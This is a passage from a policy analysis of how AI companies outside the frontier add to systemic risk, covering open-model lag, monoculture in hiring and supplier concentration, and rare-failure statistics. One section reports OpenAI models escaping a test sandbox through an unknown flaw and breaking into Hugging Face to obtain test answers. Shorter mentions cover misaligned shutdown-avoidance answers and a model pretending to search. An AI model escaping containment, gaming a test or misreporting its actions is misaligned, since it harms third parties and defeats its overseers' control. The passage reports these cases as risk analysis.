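Openness also benefits safety. Researchers need access to weights for some safety work. Williams and colleagues add that a company with the weights may be better able to find and fix problems it has introduced than one that fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service.

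How much danger open models add depends on how far they are behind the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure this as the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses Artificial Analysis's index of general capability. The research institute Epoch AI uses its own general index and, in *Open-weight models*, also gives a figure for cyber capabilities.

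| Measure | Time of measurement | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days; 177 days for the best US model |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cyber capability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cyber capability (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 |

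The shortest estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are probably too low. Developers may train on the questions of public benchmarks, deliberately or not, which raises scores without making the models more useful. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in October so that most of it used private questions or answers, the gap between the best open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. It changed several of the tests at the same time, so the private material may not explain the whole increase. Even the longest of these estimates is under a year.

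Open models can also reach high scores with relatively little training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It scored 148 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship from August 2025, scored 150, and Epoch's more speculative estimate of its training compute is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If these estimates are right, Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5's score with less than a tenth of the compute, and stayed below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

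Using these models is cheap. One AISI test had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length attempt cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results are weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

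Epoch AI tested a newer version, GLM-5.3, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A small firm could afford this, and no frontier developer would see it happen.

### Large-scale harm from companies outside the frontier

Williams and colleagues call verified cases of concrete harm by downstream developers "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that it is hard to prove a particular modification caused a particular harm, and that journalists tend to report how people misused an AI system without asking whether anyone had modified the model. For example, they note that modified versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, have made deepfakes more realistic, and they cite a Channel 4 report on hundreds of British celebrities who were victims of deepfake pornography.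 But they do not know whether the people who made those images used modified models.

The companies that sell such images are easier to identify. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that use AI to "undress" people in photographs without their consent. His office said people had visited the sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year. This figure gives an idea of the scale that small, obscure companies can reach, although it doesn't measure the number of victims, and many visitors may have made no image.

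Companion chatbots are another example. Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, reported about 20 million monthly users in 2025. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued the company over his suicide, which she blamed on his relationship with one of its chatbots, and other families later brought similar cases. The families' allegations do not prove that the product caused the deaths.

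Neither danger depends on frontier capabilities. Hacker and colleagues made this point about fake nudes, and a chatbot needs no skill in science or hacking for a lonely teenager to become attached to it. The product's purpose, its design and the number of people who used it mattered more. A test for dangerous capabilities in the underlying model would have missed all three.

These harms are less clearly systemic, even in the broad sense. They affect many people, but largely one at a time. Hacker and colleagues would require the total damage to exceed the sum of the individual harms, and it is hard to say whether it does. The cases are better evidence that companies outside the frontier can do serious harm at scale than that they can destabilise a society.

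### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face, one of the incidents behind the European Commission's second round of questions, began inside a frontier developer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had tampered with the platform's public models. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

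Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent had been running on OpenAI models. The company had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their refusals to measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment with code packages, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to the test. In a later technical report, OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to a research model used only internally, and to a lesser extent to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

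Both routes that Williams and colleagues describe contributed to the incident, but within a single frontier developer. OpenAI itself had lowered the safeguards, and the models used a large amount of computing to escape. No downstream company helped cause the incident, and rules that apply only to released products would not have covered the research model. Hugging Face, the victim, had already stopped the attack on its servers and begun to investigate with the help of open models before OpenAI's team contacted it.

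### How much do other companies add?

The incident supports the view that regulators should concentrate on a few companies, because the most extreme capabilities appear there first. Tests of Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot introduced in July 2026, also support this view. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found the model significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, describes a set of long attack scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed frontier models solved some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 reached the same level only months later.

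If a frontier developer discovers that its model can carry out a new kind of attack, defenders may have several months to repair their systems before an open model can do the same. This is a good reason to monitor frontier developers most closely. But the warning is useful only if somebody acts on it, and the frontier developer doesn't control the companies that later get the capability from an open model.

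Most products also add little to the models inside them. Goemans and colleagues accept this, citing language-learning apps, legal assistants and customer service agents as systems that often do not extend what AI can do in any important way. They also concede that many of the best-known gains from scaffolding, including Big Sleep's, relied on models at or near the frontier. That reliance would make the base model the best place to intervene. They reply that more people become able to do something dangerous as widely available models improve, even if the most capable systems remain with a few companies.

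This reply is convincing for cyberattacks, where cheap open models can already do damage, but it does not show that a typical AI company adds to the danger. Hugging Face alone reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them modified versions of others, and Williams and colleagues found few verified cases of harm from such modifications. On present evidence, capability is a reason to watch only a small minority of downstream developers, such as a firm whose coding or hacking agent is much better than the model it runs on. Goemans and colleagues admit that these firms will be hard to identify. The maker of the clinic assistant would probably not be one of them, no matter how many clinics used its product.

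## How do many ordinary AI products add up to a systemic risk?

A product that adds nothing to a model's capabilities can still contribute to a systemic risk if many organisations depend on the same supplier, their products make the same mistakes, or their automated systems react to one another. Goemans and colleagues call these "diffusion effects" and argue that nobody can predict them by examining a model. They offer no measurements, so the evidence has to come from outages, hiring and financial markets.

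### Shared suppliers

Suppose 5,000 clinics use assistants like the one in the earlier example, and each assistant fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, about five clinics lose their assistant on a typical day, and their neighbours can help. If all the assistants run on one model and fail only when it does, no clinic loses its assistant on most days, but one day in a thousand all 5,000 lose theirs at once. Each clinic has the same failure rate in both cases, so it could not tell from its own records which case it was in.

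Customers may not know when their suppliers rely on the same service. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for about a fifth of all websites, cut many people off from both ChatGPT and Claude. Cloudflare said a database change had doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection system, and the software that read the file crashed because the file exceeded its limit. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. A business that kept one chatbot as a backup for the other would have lost both, even though rival companies make them.

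An ordinary AI company can also be the shared supplier. Salesloft, a software company, sells a sales chatbot called Drift that connects to customers' databases. In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens for Drift to copy data from those databases. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, and the victims included several security companies. The attack worked because hundreds of organisations had given the same product access to their data, and it did not depend on how capable the chatbot was. The theft did not bring down a market or infrastructure, so it is better evidence that one failure can affect many organisations than that such a failure can cause systemic harm.

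### The same mistake at every employer

Products can also fail together without any outage. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular qualified applicant is one in ten billion. If the employers make identical errors, all of them reject the same 10% of qualified applicants.

Partial overlap is enough to cause much of the damage. Suppose each of the ten employers still wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, but a shared flaw makes them all reject the same 5%, and their other errors are independent. About one qualified applicant in twenty is then rejected by all ten. An auditor who checked only one employer would find the same error rate in all three cases.

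This is a clearer candidate for systemic harm than the fake nudes and companion chatbots discussed earlier, because the total damage can exceed the sum of the individual harms. Ten rejections can keep one person out of work for months, but spread over ten people, they may do each of them very little harm.

### Why firms choose the same tool

Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can do harm even when the shared tool works as intended.

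In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or a vendor's algorithm. The human evaluators make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available, and "social welfare" is the total quality of the two people hired.

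The result depends on two conditions:

- When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate in either ranking is better on average than the second candidate in that ranking. A fresh opinion is then worth more than the next name on an old list.
- The firm that hires second does better on average if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate competitor leaves better candidates behind.

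Under these conditions, for any human accuracy θ<sub>H</sub>, there is a higher algorithm accuracy θ<sub>A</sub> at which each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but both would do better if both used humans.

The proof starts with a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm. The firm prefers its own human evaluator if the algorithm is only as accurate as a human, because the evaluator gives it an independent opinion, but it prefers the algorithm if the algorithm is nearly perfect. At some accuracy in between, the two choices are equally good. At that accuracy, a firm with its own evaluator would do better if the competitor also switched to a human, because it would face weaker competition. The same is true for the competitor, so both firms would gain if both gave up the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, neither firm gains by giving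 it up alone, but both are still worse off than if they both used humans.

The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one case with three candidates, welfare is about 4% lower than with human evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected benefit falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. The effect also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under one standard statistical model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under some other assumptions it can help.

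Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that when each firm chooses what is best for itself, total welfare is at least half of what the best combination of choices would achieve, for any number of firms and sources of advice. They call this reassuring, although a loss of half would be serious. The result assumes, roughly, that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources can violate this assumption without restriction, the loss has no limit. A tool with a systematic bias against some candidates may violate it, so the guarantee may not hold in the cases that worry critics most.

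### Measured overlap between AI systems

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure whether the outcome described in the 2021 model occurs in practice. The measure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. In the example of ten employers with identical errors, the result would be a billion.

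In their experiments, models trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, even though the error rates were almost identical. Sharing a base model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of faces, the failures of classifiers built on a shared model overlapped less than those of classifiers trained from scratch, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The overlap also depended on how they adapted the shared model. Two downstream developers that start from the same model may therefore not make the same mistakes, so someone has to test their finished products to find out.

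*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later studied real hiring data, covering about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used one vendor, pymetrics, which recommended some applicants based on their results in online games. Pymetrics had 555 models for 1,746 positions, so some positions shared a model, and it reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days.

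Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten. On average, the vendor declined to recommend 41.8% of applications. If every application had independently had that chance of failing, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs and about 0.02% of those who applied for ten would have received no recommendation. This comparison is rough, but the researchers also found far more overlap than chance would produce when they used the actual rate for each job. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections were close to what independent decisions would produce, which suggests that the shared vendor caused at least some of the overlap.

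When the researchers had 495 of the vendor's models assess a sample of 939 people, at least 52 models recommended each person. But few people apply for hundreds of jobs. In a more realistic simulation, applicants had to submit 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Language models, a different type from the vendor's models, also make overlapping errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when different companies had made the models. So if a firm tries to reduce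 its risk by buying from a different supplier, the best alternatives may share many of its current model's errors.

They also simulated hiring by 20 firms that each chose a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants independently. However, all the firms used the same job description, and some applicants may have been unsuitable for it, in which case rejecting them everywhere was not an error.

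In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate models' agreement about qualifications from their shared bias. They gave ten open models pairs of invented applicants for the same job and changed the names and graduation dates to suggest a different race, gender or age. They ran each test on both the raw model and the version its developer had trained further to follow instructions. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models tended to prefer the competitor.

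The extra training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more closely about skills and experience. But the trained models also favoured younger applicants more strongly, and excluded 20.1% of applicants over 40, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. The models were fairly small and used short profiles instead of full CVs, so the figures may not apply to products that employers use. But the results show how a method that makes each model better at its task can also make many models biased in the same way.

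### If the number of jobs stays the same

Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that the fear of exclusion is exaggerated. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model.) If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. A person one firm rejects may be the best candidate left when the next firm hires. A shared algorithm may change who misses out, but it doesn't reduce the number of jobs. It could also make discrimination easier to find and correct, because there is only one ranking to examine.

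The simulations by Kim and colleagues support part of this argument. When firms used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they preferred, because they had more offers to choose from. But the firms were worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest models from several companies, which were more accurate than randomly selected models but also more alike. A rule that forced firms to use different models could therefore make hiring worse if some of those models were poor.

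The argument is convincing for total employment, but it is weaker as a defence of an error that keeps the same people out of work year after year. It also applies less well where the number of places isn't fixed. If every bank's fraud filter wrongly blocks the same customer, nobody else gains an account. If every clinic's AI assistant misses the same sign of a heart attack, correct decisions about other patients do not make up for it.

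### Automated systems that react to one another

Systems that make different decisions can also cause trouble together, even when each is harmless alone. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software repeatedly set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other seller's software set its price at about 1.2706 times the first one's. Each round of updates therefore multiplied the prices by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.27. At that rate, a $100 book costs more than $23 million after 52 rounds, roughly the price the book reached.

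A similar loop contributed to the "flash crash" in US stock markets on 6 May 2010. According to US market regulators, an investment fund used an automated program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling speed according to trading volume, without regard to price. High-frequency traders' programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders handled more than 27,000 contracts but increased their own holdings by only about 200. The price began to recover after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds.

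These programs followed fixed rules, so it is uncertain how well the lesson applies to AI agents. Agents might notice that a price is absurd and stop, but they can also act in more places and in ways their makers did not plan. Goemans and colleagues warn of poor coordination, conflict and collusion between agents. They say that testing one model cannot reveal these problems, and call for better tests of many agents together.

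Clinic assistants could get into such a loop once they can book appointments. If a hospital's scheduling system reports long waits for scans, the assistants might book earlier and at several hospitals at once. The extra bookings would lengthen the waits, leading the assistants to book even more. Each assistant would be acting in the interest of its own patients, and a test with one clinic would show nothing unusual.

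### What financial authorities watch

Financial authorities have more experience with such problems than most regulators. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. It also warned that AI trading systems could take similar positions and worsen a market fall, and that firms might not be able to quickly replace an AI supplier that failed. In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, listed reliance on a few suppliers, similar models and speed among the features of AI that could increase systemic risk.

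A 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that a third of the firms' AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common suppliers in each category made up 73% of those named for cloud services, 44% for models and 33% for data.

In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, examined how to monitor these dependencies. Its indicators cover how critical an AI service is to a firm, how concentrated the suppliers are, and how easily the firm could replace a supplier. The Board found most authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring. They lacked data and common definitions, so they could not easily compare figures between countries, and they struggled to judge which services were critical.

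Even complete figures on suppliers would be weak evidence of whether products behave alike. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, which a register of suppliers would have listed as separate.

### What a product builder could report

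The maker of the clinic assistant could reduce these risks on its own by arranging a backup supplier, limiting automatic bookings or testing a second model. But it cannot see how other firms' assistants rank the same patients, and it cannot repair a model it does not control. It may have little reason to give up an accurate model for the sake of variety, as in the 2021 hiring model. Bone and colleagues conclude that a single firm can hardly identify shared bias, and want central regulators to use standard audits that can be compared across firms.

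The firm could still supply evidence that somebody else could combine:

| Data from the firm | Use when combined with other firms' data |
|---|---|
| Model and version, cloud supplier and any backup | Estimate how many customers one fault or outage would affect |
| Number and type of customers, and the decisions the product makes without human review | Find services that could not cope with a failure |
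| The product's answers to a standard set of invented cases | Check whether different products make the same mistakes |
| Faults and near misses, with dates and model versions | Notice the same fault in several products |
| Other automated systems the product connects to, and the actions it can take | Look for possible loops |

Most of this requires no patient records. The invented cases would be the most useful addition because they could reveal shared errors before anyone is harmed, though firms that learned the cases might tune their products to them. A regulator would also need results for each use of a product, because overall results can hide problems. In the pymetrics data, the overall gap between Black and white applicants was within the usual US guideline, but about 11% of the individual jobs with enough data failed it for Black applicants.

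Fault reporting has the most support among experts. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, 70 to 91% of respondents agreed that sharing information about incidents, near misses and security threats would be effective, depending on the area of risk. The survey asked about providers of large models, but the reason for sharing is at least as strong for small firms, which see fewer cases of their own. To track wider patterns of use, Goemans and colleagues suggest sharing statistics in ways that protect privacy. Neither method would reveal a dependency that the reporting firm does not know about, such as two model developers' shared reliance on Cloudflare, so suppliers would have to report as well.

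## How does risk grow with the number of users and queries?

Risk can also grow with a product's reach without shared suppliers or shared errors, because a failure too rare to show up in testing becomes likely once people use the product often enough. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that language models now operate at such a scale that the public will regularly encounter events that testers had almost no chance of seeing. This applies to products that run on old models as well as frontier ones.

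### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a product fails on each query with probability e, and failures are independent. Over n queries, the expected number of failures is ne. Each query succeeds with probability 1 − e, so all n succeed with probability (1 − e)^n, and at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n.

Suppose the clinic assistant ranks one message in a million dangerously low, and each clinic sends it 200 messages a day. Fifty clinics send 10,000 messages a day, so a failure happens about once every 100 days. Five thousand clinics send a million messages a day, so the firm should expect an average of one failure a day, with none on about 37% of days, one on 37% and more than one on 26%.

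| Queries, at a failure rate of one in a million | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example of a million queries but approximates the chance of at least one failure as ne, the expected number of failures. This approximation is accurate only when ne is well below one. When ne equals one, it gives 100% instead of 63%.

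The chance of at least one failure matters most when a single failure would be a disaster, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. As use grows, this chance rises quickly and then levels off near certainty. For harms that add up, such as delayed diagnoses, the expected number of failures is more useful, and it keeps growing in proportion to use.

If failures grow only in proportion to use, that is a weak reason to treat a popular product as especially dangerous. A medical assistant with a hundred times as many patients may fail a hundred times as often, but it also helps a hundred times as many people, and the risk to each patient is the same. A hundred smaller assistants with the same failure rate would together do as much harm. The number of queries matters more when even one failure is unacceptable, or when heavy use brings out failures that nobody knew about.

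A rate of one in a million is also optimistic for common kinds of misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations. About 37 in every million GPT-5.4 replies broke the rules on self-harm, and about 1,100 broke the rules on sexual content. Another model graded the replies, and the figures don't describe all of ChatGPT because the sample left out business customers and users who had not agreed to share their data.

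### What a clean test record proves

If a firm runs n independent tests and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule follows from the formula above. The highest rate e still compatible with a clean record is the one that gives such a record a 5% chance, so (1 − e)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − e) ≈ −3.0. For small e, log(1 − e) is almost exactly −e, so e is about 3/n.

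After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be near 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures over ten million queries. This is an upper limit, and the real number may be far lower. The firm would need about 30 million clean tests to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten million.

Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators also want companies to use it for side effects first discovered after a drug goes on sale, instead of estimating their frequency from voluntary reports by doctors and patients. The rule may make a side effect that nobody saw in the trial seem more common than it is.

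AI companies often test on a much smaller scale. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer service agents in batches of 100 simulated conversations. A batch without failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million conversations. The batches suit Nubank's purpose, which is to catch obvious faults before it evaluates an agent with real customers, but they would be poor evidence that a dangerous failure is rare.

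Even OpenAI's much larger samples can miss rare failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 replies. They assumed that they would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They could therefore rule out only kinds more common than about 0.003%, so a rarer kind could still appear almost 300 times in ten million replies. They also warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The formula above gives a 9.5% chance that it would.

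### Forecasting failures that no test has found

A count of failures leaves out how close the model came to failing on the other queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to forecast what will happen at a larger scale.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a dangerous answer. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single response to it shows a specified unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate this probability by giving the model the same query many times. If the behaviour is one particular sentence, they can calculate the probability directly from those the model assigns to each word.

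Jones and colleagues derive several measures of risk from these probabilities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If 1,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the worst-query risk is 0.1% but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one query has a probability of 63% and the others have a probability of zero, the aggregate risk is the same, but anyone who learns that query can use it repeatedly.

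The forecast extends a pattern in the highest elicitation probabilities to larger numbers of queries:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, its logarithm is close to a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
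3. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and the logarithm of this is −log n.
4. Put this into the line to get −log n = aQ(n) + b, and solve for the score: Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Jones and colleagues print the formula in the fourth step with a minus sign before b, which does not follow from their previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) has a plus sign there.

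Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, is the reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of data, the highest value in a large sample approximately follows one of three distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail in which log S is nearly straight. Jones and colleagues assume their scores belong to this type, and their data mostly fit.

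Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. If the line continues, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent by 1.5. One query in 10,000 then has a probability of at least 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has at least 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%. (With the sign as printed, the last figure would be 99.6%.) A test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no bad answers, but its elicitation probabilities would still have indicated the higher risk at larger scale.

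Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others for four of Anthropic's models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe product.

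The method's average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the baseline. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been wrong by a factor of thousands.

Jones and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to what happens when companies build on someone else's model. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes for its product, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then forecast how strongly the worst of these prompts would push the model towards misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as choosing to avoid being shut down. The forecast probabilities were wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. A model's risk may therefore grow with the number of products built on it, as well as the number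 of queries. But a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in a real product.

All these experiments used test queries of the same kind as the later ones. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tested, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The test was hard because the forecasts used only 44 prompts, and an offensive first word is a crude measure of harm.

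Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a forecast can fail because the tail is not straight or because the test set lacks a rare, risky kind of query. If one query in 10,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million real queries will contain about 100. Extending the line differently cannot fix this if the ordinary queries carry no information about the rare ones. A low forecast is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a high one is a good reason to investigate.

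### The same question asked 10,000 times

In a popular product, many people ask nearly the same thing. Angell and colleagues show how this repetition can affect risk in small open models, the kind a product builder might choose because they are cheap to run. Using 313 harmful requests with no tricks to get around the models' safeguards, they compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

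| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B refuses most of the requests almost every time, so these figures do not mean that it gives harmful answers 74% of the time. A firm that tested each request once would conclude that Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 were about equally safe, and miss a large difference between them.

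Errors by the judge could inflate the results, because a request counts if even one of its 10,000 answers is flagged. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average would mark about 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests the judge was more reliable than this, at least with that model's refusals.

More users also means the same question gets phrased in more ways. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the models. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A result for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of the answers a large and varied public will get.

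Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reached similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but their method requires access to the model's weights. They tested only single answers from models that do not reason at length, so the results may not apply to newer models or longer conversations.

### Many small products

The same arithmetic applies to a whole market. Suppose 10,000 products each handle 100,000 queries, and each query has a one in ten million chance of a serious failure. Together the products handle a billion queries, so the expected number of serious failures is 100.

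The expected number of failures per product is only 0.01, so each product has about a 1% chance of failing at least once. About 99% of the firms therefore never see a failure, and could truthfully tell a regulator so. Nearly all of the roughly 100 others see exactly one, and could easily mistake it for a freak event.

A firm could not do much better by studying its own records more carefully. If it found no failures in 100,000 queries, it could conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 in 100,000 (by the rule of three), a bound 300 times the true rate. Someone who pooled all the firms' records and found 100 failures could estimate the rate to within about 20%. The firms would have to recognise and report their failures, though. If they noticed only one in ten, the pool would contain about ten cases.

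A single product with a billion queries and the same failure rate would cause the same expected harm, but its maker would see all 100 failures and could look for a common cause. Splitting a market among many small firms does not reduce this kind of risk, and it makes the failures harder to notice.

### Where the formulas mislead

The formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes that failures are independent, but they may not be when products share a model. Suppose the failures in the market above come in clusters of 1,000. The average is still 100 failures per billion queries, because the formula ne holds whether or not failures are independent. But about nine in ten sets of a billion queries would have no failures, and most of the rest would have 1,000. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence against clustered failures than against independent ones.

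Correlation can also make tests less informative. If a firm runs 3,000 tests by repeating 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the product nearly always handles a given scenario the same way, the firm learns little more than it would from 30 tests. The rule of three would then give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 10%, not 0.1%.

The failure rate may also change as a product grows. Suppose the clinic assistant fails on one message in ten million from general clinics, and the firm starts selling it to cancer clinics, where it fails on one in ten thousand. Even if these clinics send only 1% of the messages, the average failure rate rises elevenfold. If the total number of messages also grows tenfold, there will be about 110 times as many failures.

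OpenAI's data give mixed evidence on how much such changes matter. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between successive models, though OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods. They forecast GPT-5.4's rates by having it answer conversations that users had begun with an earlier model. Most of their forecasts, for this and earlier models, were within a factor of two to five of the measured rates.

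The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for the model's habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The largest errors were attributed mainly to differences between the simulated and real set-ups, without which the largest would have been a factor of about 2.5. So changes in what users asked had a modest effect, but ChatGPT already had a huge and varied user base. Users may change much more when a product grows from fifty clinics to five thousand.

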